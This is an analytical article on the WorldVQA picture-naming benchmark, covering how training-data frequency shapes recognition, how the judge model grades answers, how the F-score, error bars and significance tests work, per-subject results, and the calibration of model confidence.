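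Word frequency can also be a misleading estimate of how often a model has seen pictures of something. One of Moonshot's published samples is a still from the Japanese animated film *Your Name*. The words "your name" appear in many captions that have nothing to do with the film, so a simple count would make the film seem far more familiar to the model than it is. The count can also be too low, as when pictures of a bird species are common but are captioned just "bird".

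### What training frequency predicts

Researchers with access to a model's training data can count pictures as well as words. The best-known such study is Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues' *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They measured how often 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests, including kinds of animals, aircraft and food, appeared in five public training sets. They searched the captions for the concept's name, used an image-tagging model to look for it in the pictures, and counted the examples where both searches found it.

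They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which identifies a picture by finding the best match among a list of names, and the other 24 generated pictures from text. For CLIP, accuracy rose in a straight line as frequency grew exponentially. Roughly,

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(*f*)

where *f* is the number of training examples containing the concept, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and test. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore adds as much accuracy as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This makes the long tail expensive to learn, since each further step takes ten times as many examples.

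Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training set is more likely to contain pictures similar to the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar examples from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but the relationship with frequency remained. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial pictures and captions.

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. These models are old now, and they choose from a list, which is easier than producing a name unaided, so the numbers don't carry over to WorldVQA. But Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern.

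The study also helps to judge the MetaCLIP comparison. The caption and picture shared none of the studied concepts in 5% to 36% of training examples, depending on the dataset, so a caption count would include many pictures that don't show the thing named. Even so, the relationship between frequency and accuracy held when Udandarao and colleagues counted captions alone. Concept frequencies also correlated across four of the public datasets, at 0.63 to 0.97. Word counts from one web collection are therefore a reasonable rough guide to what models trained on another have seen, including models whose training data is secret.

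Some substitutes for training frequency are much worse than MetaCLIP's counts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often they appear in a large collection of training text. MetaCLIP's counts come from web captions, which are much closer to what multimodal models train on.

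Studies of newer multimodal models also link difficulty to frequency. *From Head to Tail* (2025) found that rare entities accounted for most of the failures it examined in LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL were better at recognizing emotions whose names have historically been used more often, in both English and Chinese. That result could reflect familiarity with the word as much as with the facial expression, and Moonshot's analysis has the same ambiguity.

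These correlations don't rule out the possibility that rare things are harder to tell apart. Many rare birds, for instance, look like other birds. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested this by further training models on data in which every category appeared equally often. The models had recognized some fine-grained categories much better than others, and the paper concluded that this unevenness came mainly from the training data, not from some categories being harder to learn. This is the strongest support for Moonshot's view that rarity causes the difficulty, although it comes from different questions and models.

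Frequency doesn't explain all of the difficulty. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) generated pictures that each combined two concepts and tested CLIP models on them. They ranked the pictures by how often the two concepts appear together in training captions, relative to chance. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the top 5% of pictures than on the bottom 5%, and the effect held even for common concepts. A familiar object can therefore be hard to recognize in an unfamiliar setting. Some of WorldVQA's pictures may be hard for this reason, since Moonshot replaced widely copied photographs with video frames, and counting how often an object's name appears wouldn't reveal it.

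## Grading answers and computing the scores

Moonshot gives each model a picture with the instruction "Please provide as much detail as possible in your answer", followed by the question. A second model, the judge, compares the reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or unattempted. All the launch scores come from counts of these three labels.

### How the judge labels an answer

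The judge is GPT-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. For the photograph of the Greek Hound, it would receive the question ("What breed of dog is in the picture?"), the tested model's reply and the reference answer, but not the picture. Zhou and colleagues instruct it to ignore differences in formatting, punctuation, language and abbreviation, and focus on meaning and level of detail. The judge writes a brief explanation and then the label.

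"Greek Hound" would be correct, and so would the same name in Chinese. "A hound" would be incorrect because it is less specific than the reference answer, and "Beagle" would be incorrect because it is the wrong breed. "I don't know" would be graded as unattempted.

The judge's instructions contain six worked examples. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReVision*, a study of models that use search tools, summarize them as follows:

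| Reference answer | Model's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High winds | A severe storm, tornado or hurricane | Correct |
| via (a brand) | "via browser" | Correct |
| Longji terraces | Terraces, without the name | Incorrect |
| Yantai apples | An uncertain guess of Aksu apples | Incorrect |
| Wout Weghorst (a footballer) | Can't identify the athlete | Unattempted |
| Japanese rhinoceros beetle | Suggests asking an expert | Unattempted |

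As the apple example shows, a model that replies "I'm not sure, maybe it's B" when the answer is A gets the same label as one that states B with certainty. A hedged guess that is right should still count as correct, so expressing doubt doesn't affect a model's score. Moonshot measured confidence with a separate prompt.

The three labels follow those of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions without pictures. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test. (SimpleVQA has a similar name but comes from a different team.) Both sets of grading rules use Weghorst as an example. Under SimpleQA's rules, a reply that gives the right name along with a wrong one is incorrect. None of Moonshot's six examples covers that case directly, and the one about high winds accepts a reply that offers two alternatives.

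EvalScope runs WorldVQA with only the question, leaving out the request for detail in Moonshot's prompt. A model might then answer "What bird is in the picture?" with "a small songbird" and get no credit, even if it could have named the species.

### Answers that are more or less specific than the reference

Under Moonshot's rule, an answer passes if it is at least as specific as the reference answer and fails otherwise. Passing more specific answers can let doubtful ones through. In the full version of the "high winds" example, the model describes a storm with very strong winds, probably a tornado or a hurricane. In the judge's sample explanation, this answer passes because a tornado is a more specific type of high wind.

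But the reference answer only establishes that the picture shows strong wind. The picture could show palm trees bending in an ordinary gale, in which case "tornado" would be false. The reply might still deserve credit for mentioning high winds, but the example teaches the judge to accept the tornado itself.

The same thing could happen with the "Night monkey" question, where a model that names a particular species should pass even if the species is wrong. The judge can't check the species because it has only the text. Moonshot's prompt encourages such answers by asking for as much detail as possible, and a wrong extra detail doesn't lower the score when the reference answer is broad. So some answers marked correct may contain a hallucination. This is less of a problem when the reference answer is already specific, like "Chestnut Shortwing".

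The second half of the rule makes WorldVQA stricter than SimpleQA. SimpleQA's judge labels a vague but true reply "not attempted", while WorldVQA's labels it incorrect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 30 right, giving a wrong name for 50, and giving a true but vague answer like "flower" for 20. Its accuracy is 30% under either rule. The share of attempted questions it gets right is 30% under WorldVQA's rule and 37.5% under SimpleQA's, which leaves out the 20 vague answers. Zhou and colleagues treat this share as a sign of how prone a model is to hallucinate, but on WorldVQA it also falls when a model gives vague but true answers.

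Other researchers grade vague answers separately from wrong ones. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, propose partial credit for an answer like "conifer" when the picture shows a Norway spruce. They place both names in a tree of categories and measure separately how correct and how specific the answer is. The judge in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) assigns one of six labels, including "less specific" for a nearby broader category and "generic" for a much broader one. Moonshot could regrade its stored answers this way, without rerunning the models, to show how many errors were false names rather than vague answers.

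### Three scores from the same labels

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *u* the number of unattempted questions, the first two scores are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *u*)

correct given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

The third, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of these two. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number:

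F-score = 2 × accuracy × correct given attempted / (accuracy + correct given attempted)

Written in terms of the counts, this simplifies to 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *u*).

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is a useful example because it declined more often than any other model at launch. It got 24.5% of the questions right and left 16.3% unattempted, so it attempted 83.7% and got 59.2% wrong. Its correct given attempted is 24.5 / 83.7, or 29.3%. Its F-score is

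2 × 24.5 × 29.3 / (24.5 + 29.3) ≈ 26.7%

Both results match the figures in Kimi's release post.

The paper's description of the F-score doesn't match its own figures. Zhou and colleagues write that it combines the attempt rate with correct given attempted. For GPT-5.1 that would be

2 × 83.7 × 29.3 / (83.7 + 29.3) ≈ 43%

The paper misstates the formula for the F-score, but its published F-scores are sound. They use accuracy where the text has the attempt rate, as Wei and colleagues did for SimpleQA. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B confirm this. It attempted every question, and its accuracy, correct given attempted and F-score are all 23.5%. The formula in the text would give it an F-score of 38% and Gemini 3 Pro about 64%, which would contradict the paper's statement that no model passed 50%.

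Zhou and colleagues also read too much into GPT-5.1's numbers when they say the gap between its correct given attempted and its F-score shows that it "answers only when certain". For a model that attempts a share *a* of the questions, the F-score is always 2*a* / (1 + *a*) times correct given attempted. GPT-5.1 attempted 83.7% of the questions, which makes this factor 0.91. A model that skipped the same share of questions at random would show the same proportional gap. GPT-5.1 was also wrong on 71% of the questions it attempted, so it often answered without good grounds for certainty.

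### What each score rewards

Moonshot's main ranking uses accuracy, which counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" both as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on the other 60 and gets them all wrong. The second declines to answer 40 of those 60 and gets 20 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but the second gives a third as many false or inadequate answers.

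OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example from SimpleQA, in which the more cautious model has slightly lower accuracy. The table shows both pairs, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct given attempted (%) | F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that guesses | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
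| Invented model that declines | 40 | 40 | 20 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 1 | 75 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 52 | 26 | 45.8 | 29.7 |

An experiment on the same test shows how judging models by accuracy can discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and decline if their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, so a developer using that measure would have rejected the change.

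Correct given attempted has the opposite weakness. A model that answers one easy question and declines the other 2,999 scores 100%.

Zhou and colleagues say the F-score penalizes "over-aggressive guessing", but it does so only weakly. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains by guessing when it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but the real threshold is lower. Let *D* stand for 2*c* + 2*i* + *u*, so that the F-score is 2*c* / *D*. Replacing an "I don't know" with a guess adds 1 to *D*, and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right. If the guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected F-score is (2*c* + 2*p*) / (*D* + 1). This is higher than before whenever *p* is greater than *c* / *D*, which is half the current F-score. GPT-5.1 would therefore have gained from any guess with more than about a 13% chance of being right, and Gemini 3 Pro from any above about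 24%.

Subtracting points for wrong answers lets the test's designer choose the threshold for guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. Wei and colleagues suggested this scheme as an alternative to the F-score, but noted that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

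Deducting half a point for each wrong answer on WorldVQA would be enough to put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ahead of the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 got 28.0% of the questions right and 66.6% wrong, while GPT-5.1 got 24.5% right and 59.2% wrong. GPT-5.2's 3.5-point lead in accuracy therefore came with 7.4 points more wrong answers, and the two models' scores for correct given attempted are almost the same, at 29.5% and 29.3%.

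The choice of score makes little difference for most of the launch results, since 12 of the 16 models declined fewer than 4% of the questions. It matters more when models score close together. Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2.5 by 1.1 points on accuracy but by only 0.4 points on correct given attempted, because Kimi declined slightly more often.

Moonshot's prompt also doesn't explain the scoring. A model that declines to answer may be cautious by habit, and might have guessed if told that wrong answers aren't penalized. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rules in the question. When they did this on SimpleQA, the cautious GPT-5 model in the table overtook o4-mini. Moonshot later reported results for a variant called ForceAnswer, whose name suggests that models must answer.

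### How often the judge is wrong

Moonshot checked the judge by having people grade 160 randomly chosen answers. They agreed with the judge on all but three, or 98.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's error rate is about 0.4% to 5.4%, which corresponds to about 12 to 160 wrong labels among each model's 3,000 answers, with a best estimate of 56.

Errors that are equally likely to help or hurt a model mostly cancel out. If two models each had 56 such errors, the errors would typically change the gap between them by √(56 + 56), or about 11 questions. At the top of the interval, the change would be about 18. Gemini 3 Pro led Kimi K2.5 by about 33 questions, so random grading errors alone probably didn't produce its lead, though they add to the ordinary sampling error in both scores.

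The bigger risk is that the judge grades one model more leniently than another, perhaps because of how the models phrase their answers. Moonshot doesn't say which models or languages its 160 answers came from, or whether the judge was too strict or too lenient on the three it got wrong.

Several studies from 2026 compare judge models with people on similar tasks. *Grounded or Guessing?* and *VISTAQA* compare them on answers about pictures, *Blind Men and the Elephant* on questions about rare facts, *ENC-QA* on questions about nautical charts, and *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* on answers that vary in level of detail.

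| Source | Judge | Answers checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grounded or Guessing?* | GPT-5-mini, with the picture | 348 | 98.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-oss-120b | 160 | 98.1% |
| *ENC-QA* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 93.5% |
| *VISTAQA* | GPT-5.4 | 250 | 93.2% |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers from four models | 90.1% to 93.4% |
| *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* | A language model without web access | 96 | 89.6% to 92.7% |

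Moonshot's figure is at the high end but believable. Most WorldVQA answers are single names, which are easy to compare. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested the same judge model, GPT-oss-120b, against strict text matching and found 96.6% agreement on 1,770 answers. Most disagreements involved replies that the text-matching program couldn't parse.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* also shows that a judge model can overscore some models more than others. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all four models higher scores than people did, by 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 points for itself. The ranking stayed the same because the models were far enough apart, but the 1.1-point difference between those two figures equals Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.5 on WorldVQA.

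Judgments about detail are hard for people too. In *ENC-QA*, the judge accepted "Big Island Passage" when the reference answer was "Big Island", but both human graders rejected it. Both human graders accepted "Buckeye Reef 2" for "Buckeye Reef", but the judge rejected it. The human graders disagreed over whether "contour line" was specific enough for "depth contour". WorldVQA's rule requires this judgment whenever a reply and a reference answer differ in detail, and a random sample of 160 answers may include few such cases.

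Language is another possible source of bias. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared the judge model M-Prometheus-14B with human graders in six languages. On one set of short factual questions, the share of answers the judge marked correct matched the human graders' share when the model had to reply in English, but was 11.3 points too low for Chinese and 14 points too low for Hindi. These figures rest on about 50 answers per language, and M-Prometheus-14B is much smaller than WorldVQA's judge, GPT-oss-120b, so WorldVQA's error is probably smaller. If the judge made an 11.3-point error on WorldVQA's Chinese questions, which are 36% of the total, a model's overall score would fall by about four points. Models that answer many Chinese questions correctly would lose the most. Moonshot could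 test for this bias by auditing a few hundred answers in each language.

Judge models can also overrule a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with false ones and had 13 judge models grade by the new answers. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were random, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. WorldVQA should be less exposed to this problem because its judge, GPT-oss-120b, can't see the picture, and a question like "What bird is in the picture?" doesn't hint at which bird it is. The judge will usually follow the reference answer, even when that answer is wrong.

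## Reading the launch results by model and subject

Moonshot's launch results cover 16 models available in early 2026, and the table shows ten of them. The overall scores come from the 3,000 questions outside the People category. Accuracy is a percentage. The scores for single subjects are F-scores, which are close to accuracy for models that rarely decline to answer.

| Model | Company | Accuracy (%) | Unattempted (%) | Nature | Entertainment | Sports |
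|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 47.4 | 0.6 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 46.3 | 2.1 | 40.6 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36.9 | 0.1 | 37.1 | 34.2 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 36.8 | 3.4 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 54.9 |
| Seed-1.5-vision-pro | ByteDance | 34.9 | 1.6 | 41.4 | 33.6 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 28.0 | 5.4 | 24.3 | 24.8 | 40.8 |
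| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 24.5 | 16.3 | 27.3 | 18.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Alibaba | 23.5 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 15.5 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 21.1 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 30.3 |
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | Moonshot | 12.0 | 3.3 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 17.7 |

The other six models scored between 14.8% and 22.2%. All these scores are low partly because Moonshot chose questions that were hard for models of that generation, but the models differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro named almost four times as many things as Kimi-VL-16B-A3B.

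Model size probably explains some of the spread in scores. Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, outscored Kimi-VL, which has about 16 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B also beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, by 23.5% to 17.7%. More parameters give a model more room to store links between how things look and what they are called, although the models in each pair may also differ in their training data.

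### How large a gap has to be

A model's score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary pool and estimates how far the score would move if someone drew a new sample. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

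For Gemini 3 Pro, *p* is 0.474 and *n* is 3,000, which gives a standard error of 0.91 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 1.8 points, so its score is best read as between 45.6% and 49.2%.

The margin for a gap between two models is wider, because both scores are uncertain. If nothing is known about how their answers overlap, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

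The margin of error on the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 is 2.5 points. Gemini leads by 1.1 points, so the plausible range runs from a 1.4-point lead for Kimi to a 3.6-point lead for Gemini, and the launch results don't establish which is better at naming things. Kimi's 9.4-point lead over third-placed Gemini 2.5 Pro is far outside the margin of error.

These margins may be too small because they assume that the questions are independent. WorldVQA asks about many dog breeds and many birds, and a model trained on a good dog encyclopedia will tend to get many of the dog questions right. On three benchmarks with grouped questions, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. WorldVQA's groups are looser than Miller's, which include several questions about a single passage, so the effect may be smaller, but 1.8 points is probably still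 a minimum.

Ranking 16 models implies 120 comparisons between pairs, and some gaps will look convincing by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair looked different in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 120 pairs, a gap must be about 3.5 standard errors wide to count as significant, instead of 1.96.

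Ranking the 16 models by accuracy gives 15 gaps between neighbors. Only five of these exceed the ordinary margin, and only two exceed the Bonferroni-corrected margin: the 9.4 points between Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 6.9 points between Seed-1.5-vision-pro and GPT-5.2. The launch table therefore supports a leading pair, a second group of three models between 34.9% and 36.9%, and a third group of 11 between 12.0% and 28.0%. Within the third group, neighbors are hard to separate, but distant models clearly differ.

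Even on much larger tests, the gap between two models ranked next to each other is often small enough that it could be due to chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) analyzed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a 14,042-question test of academic knowledge, and found this was true of three of the eight gaps.

### Comparing the models question by question

Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 answered the same questions, so a version of WorldVQA with more obscure songbirds would probably have lowered both scores. The 2.5-point margin of error is calculated as if they had taken different tests. A paired comparison accounts for the shared questions by using only those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

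McNemar's test, one of the methods in Chandrahas's software, works this way. If *b* is the number of questions that only Gemini got right and *c* the number that only Kimi got right, the test calculates

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A value above 1.96 counts as a clear difference at the 5% level. Gemini's lead is about 33 questions, so *b* − *c* is about 33. The value reaches 1.96 only if the models disagreed on at most 283 questions, or about 9% of the test. If their correct answers were completely unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 1,490.

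The true number of disagreements is probably somewhere between the two. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on a range of benchmarks and found that the standard error of the gap in a paired comparison is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For Gemini and Kimi, that would mean about 750 disagreements and a margin of 1.8 points, so their 1.1-point gap would still be within the margin. Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests, so the rule may not fit picture naming exactly, but two models from different companies are unlikely to agree on 91% of such difficult questions.

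Pairing could help separate some models with close scores lower in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Seed-1.5-vision-pro by 1.9 points, which is within the unpaired margin of 2.4 points but above the 1.7-point margin from Wang's rule.

The test requires a record of whether each model got each question right. Outsiders can't run it from the public dataset by Zhou and colleagues, which contains the questions and reference answers but no model replies. Moonshot could publish its graded answers, or someone could run both models again. Asking every question several times and averaging the results would help further, because a model's answer can change between runs. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 questions, pairing reduces the smallest gap that counts as significant from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

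### Strong and weak subjects

Scores for single subjects have wider margins of error because they rest on fewer questions. Sports has only 142 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 59.4 has a margin of about 8 points. Kimi K2.5 scored 64.8, a lead of roughly eight questions, but the unpaired margin for that gap is 11 points. For the three largest categories, each with just over 500 questions, Gemini's margin is a little over 4 points.

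Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are strong in Brands and Sports and weak in Nature and Culture. To check this, the table uses their published F-scores for all 16 models. It shows how far models score above or below their own overall scores in each category, on average.

| Category | Questions | Average difference from overall (points) | Models above their overall score | Models for which it was the lowest category |
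|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 142 | +11.3 | 16 | 0 |
| Brands | 260 | +5.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Transportation | 306 | +2.3 | 13 | 0 |
| Objects | 437 | +0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Geography | 512 | 0.0 | 10 | 1 |
| Nature | 326 | −0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Culture | 506 | −2.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Entertainment | 511 | −5.5 | 2 | 10 |

The results support the claim about Sports and Brands. The claim that models are weak in Nature isn't true in general, since half of them scored higher there than overall. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.1 in Nature and 23.5 overall, and Seed-1.5-vision-pro scored 41.4 in Nature and 35.2 overall. Kimi K2.5 was weaker in Nature, scoring 40.6 there and 46.8 overall.

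Every model scored lower on Culture than overall, but usually not by much. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 47.2 on Culture and 47.5 overall. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 16 answered the same 506 questions. If the annotators chose slightly harder items for Culture than for other subjects, every model would have scored lower on it.

Entertainment, which covers films, television and video games, was the models' clearest weakness, though Zhou and colleagues don't mention it. It was the lowest category for ten of the 16 models, including both Claude models, both Grok models and five of the six open models, whose weights anyone can download. Grok 4 Fast scored 8.3 in entertainment and 18.9 overall. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of models as "pop-culture savvy".

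Refusals can't fully explain the lower scores in Entertainment. The two Grok models declined at most 0.2% of all questions and had the largest drops in the category, while Qwen3-VL-235B declined none and still scored 8 points below its overall score. Those models mostly gave answers that were wrong or too vague. Refusals could have lowered the scores of the Claude models and GPT-5.1, which declined more often, since a model that avoids identifying people could also decline to name a film from a still that shows its actors. Moonshot doesn't break down unattempted questions by category, so this can't be checked.

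Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are the two exceptions, with Entertainment scores slightly above their overall scores. Kimi leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 19 points in Entertainment, compared with 4 to 10 points in every other category. Entertainment makes up 17% of the questions but accounts for about a third of Kimi's overall lead. A user who wants to identify plants or vehicles would therefore see a smaller gap between the two models than the gap in their overall scores.

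Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores in Brands and Sports to how often these subjects appear on the web. That is plausible, but the choice of questions could produce the same result. Their frequency comparison showed that the brands in the test tend to have common names, so Moonshot may have picked brands that are better known than the birds it picked. Some sports questions also have few possible answers, since there are far fewer gymnastics events to choose from than the thousands of bird species. A higher score in Brands than in Nature therefore doesn't show that a model knows a larger share of the world's brands than of its species.

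### Why the People category doesn't count

Moonshot left out the 500 pictures of public figures, 14.29% of the original questions, because of refusals by closed models, which users can reach only through their makers' services. Zhou and colleagues attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules. A model trained not to identify faces may still be able to recognize the person, so counting its refusals as failures would measure company policy instead of knowledge.

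The six open models did answer, and their F-scores show how uneven this kind of knowledge is:

| Open model | People | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 13.1 | 17.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.7 | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 7.4 | 12.2 |

The two largest models did better on people than on other subjects, and the four smaller ones did worse.

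Leaving out these questions worked against Moonshot. With them included, Kimi K2.5's accuracy would have been about 47%. If Gemini 3 Pro had refused all 500 questions, its accuracy would have dropped from 47.4% to 40.6%, and Kimi would have come first.

### Moonshot's stake in the results

Moonshot built WorldVQA, ran the launch tests and placed second with its own model, Kimi K2.5. Some of its choices could have favored Kimi, even unintentionally. Most of the entities in the test came from internal word lists. If Moonshot also used those lists to collect training pictures, Kimi would have trained on more examples of the things in the test. Moonshot also chose the settings for its rivals' models, and poor settings would have lowered their scores.

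ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) provides a check on the second concern because it gives WorldVQA scores for three of the launch models. ByteDance marks scores taken from technical reports with an asterisk, and these have none, so they appear to come from its own runs. The table compares them with Moonshot's scores and includes both companies' scores on the older SimpleVQA benchmark.

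| Model | WorldVQA, Moonshot (%) | WorldVQA, ByteDance (%) | SimpleVQA, Moonshot (%) | SimpleVQA, ByteDance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 47.5 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 69.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 26.3 | 55.8 | 54.1 |

ByteDance and Moonshot report almost identical WorldVQA scores for Gemini and Claude. ByteDance's score for GPT-5.2 is 1.7 points lower than Moonshot's, which could reflect chance, different settings or a different judge model. The two companies' results don't always agree this closely, since their SimpleVQA scores for Claude Opus 4.5 are nearly 12 points apart. ByteDance competes with Moonshot and had no obvious reason to support its numbers, so the comparison is good evidence that Moonshot didn't handicap these three rivals.

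ByteDance's model card leaves out Kimi K2.5, so it can't be used to check the score Moonshot reported for that model. A rerun by another company would reveal a mistake in the score, but not an advantage Kimi got from its training. If Kimi had learned from pictures gathered with Moonshot's word lists, it would do well no matter who ran the test.

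## Testing whether models know when they are wrong

A wrong name does less harm if it comes with a warning that the model is unsure. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that asked models for as much detail as possible, a best guess, and then a score from 0 to 100% for their confidence in their own answers.

Moonshot ran this test on only five models: Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B. The Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, isn't among the 16 models in the launch table. All five were overconfident, but Moonshot published no confidence results for GPT-5.2 or for any Claude, Grok or GLM model, so The Decoder's statement that "every model tested" was overconfident covers only these five.

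### What calibration error measures

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Moonshot's main measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

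ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of those that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence.

Suppose a model gives 85 answers at 95% confidence and gets 45 of them right, or 52.9%. It gives another 15 answers at 60% confidence and gets 5 right, or 33.3%. Its ECE is

0.85 × |52.9 − 95| + 0.15 × |33.3 − 60| ≈ 39.8 points

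The model's average confidence is 89.75% and its accuracy is 50%, so the difference is also about 39.8 points. This difference always equals the calibration error when a model is overconfident in every bin, because the sum then reduces to average confidence minus accuracy. In that case the number of bins, which Moonshot doesn't give, doesn't affect the result.

A model can have a low ECE even if its ratings don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model with Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 47.4% could rate every answer at 47% and have an ECE of only 0.4 points. Another model with the same accuracy might rate every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 90%. Its ECE would be about 47 points, but anyone who noticed the pattern could tell exactly which answers were right.

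AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model that always gives 47% as its confidence scores 0.5, and the one in the worked example scores only 0.55. Moonshot didn't report AUROC for WorldVQA.

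### How overconfident the five models were

The table lists Moonshot's ECE figures, a second measure that Moonshot calls slope, and accuracy from the main test. The last two columns are estimates. Average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which assumes each model was overconfident in every bin and about as accurate as in the main test.

| Model | ECE (points) | Slope | Accuracy (%) | Estimated average confidence (%) | Accuracy divided by estimated confidence |
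|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 0.550 | 46.3 | 84.2 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3 | 0.396 | 24.5 | 66.8 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0 | 0.541 | 47.4 | 91.4 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 64.8 | 0.261 | Not published | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 69.0 | 0.252 | 23.5 | 92.5 | 0.254 |

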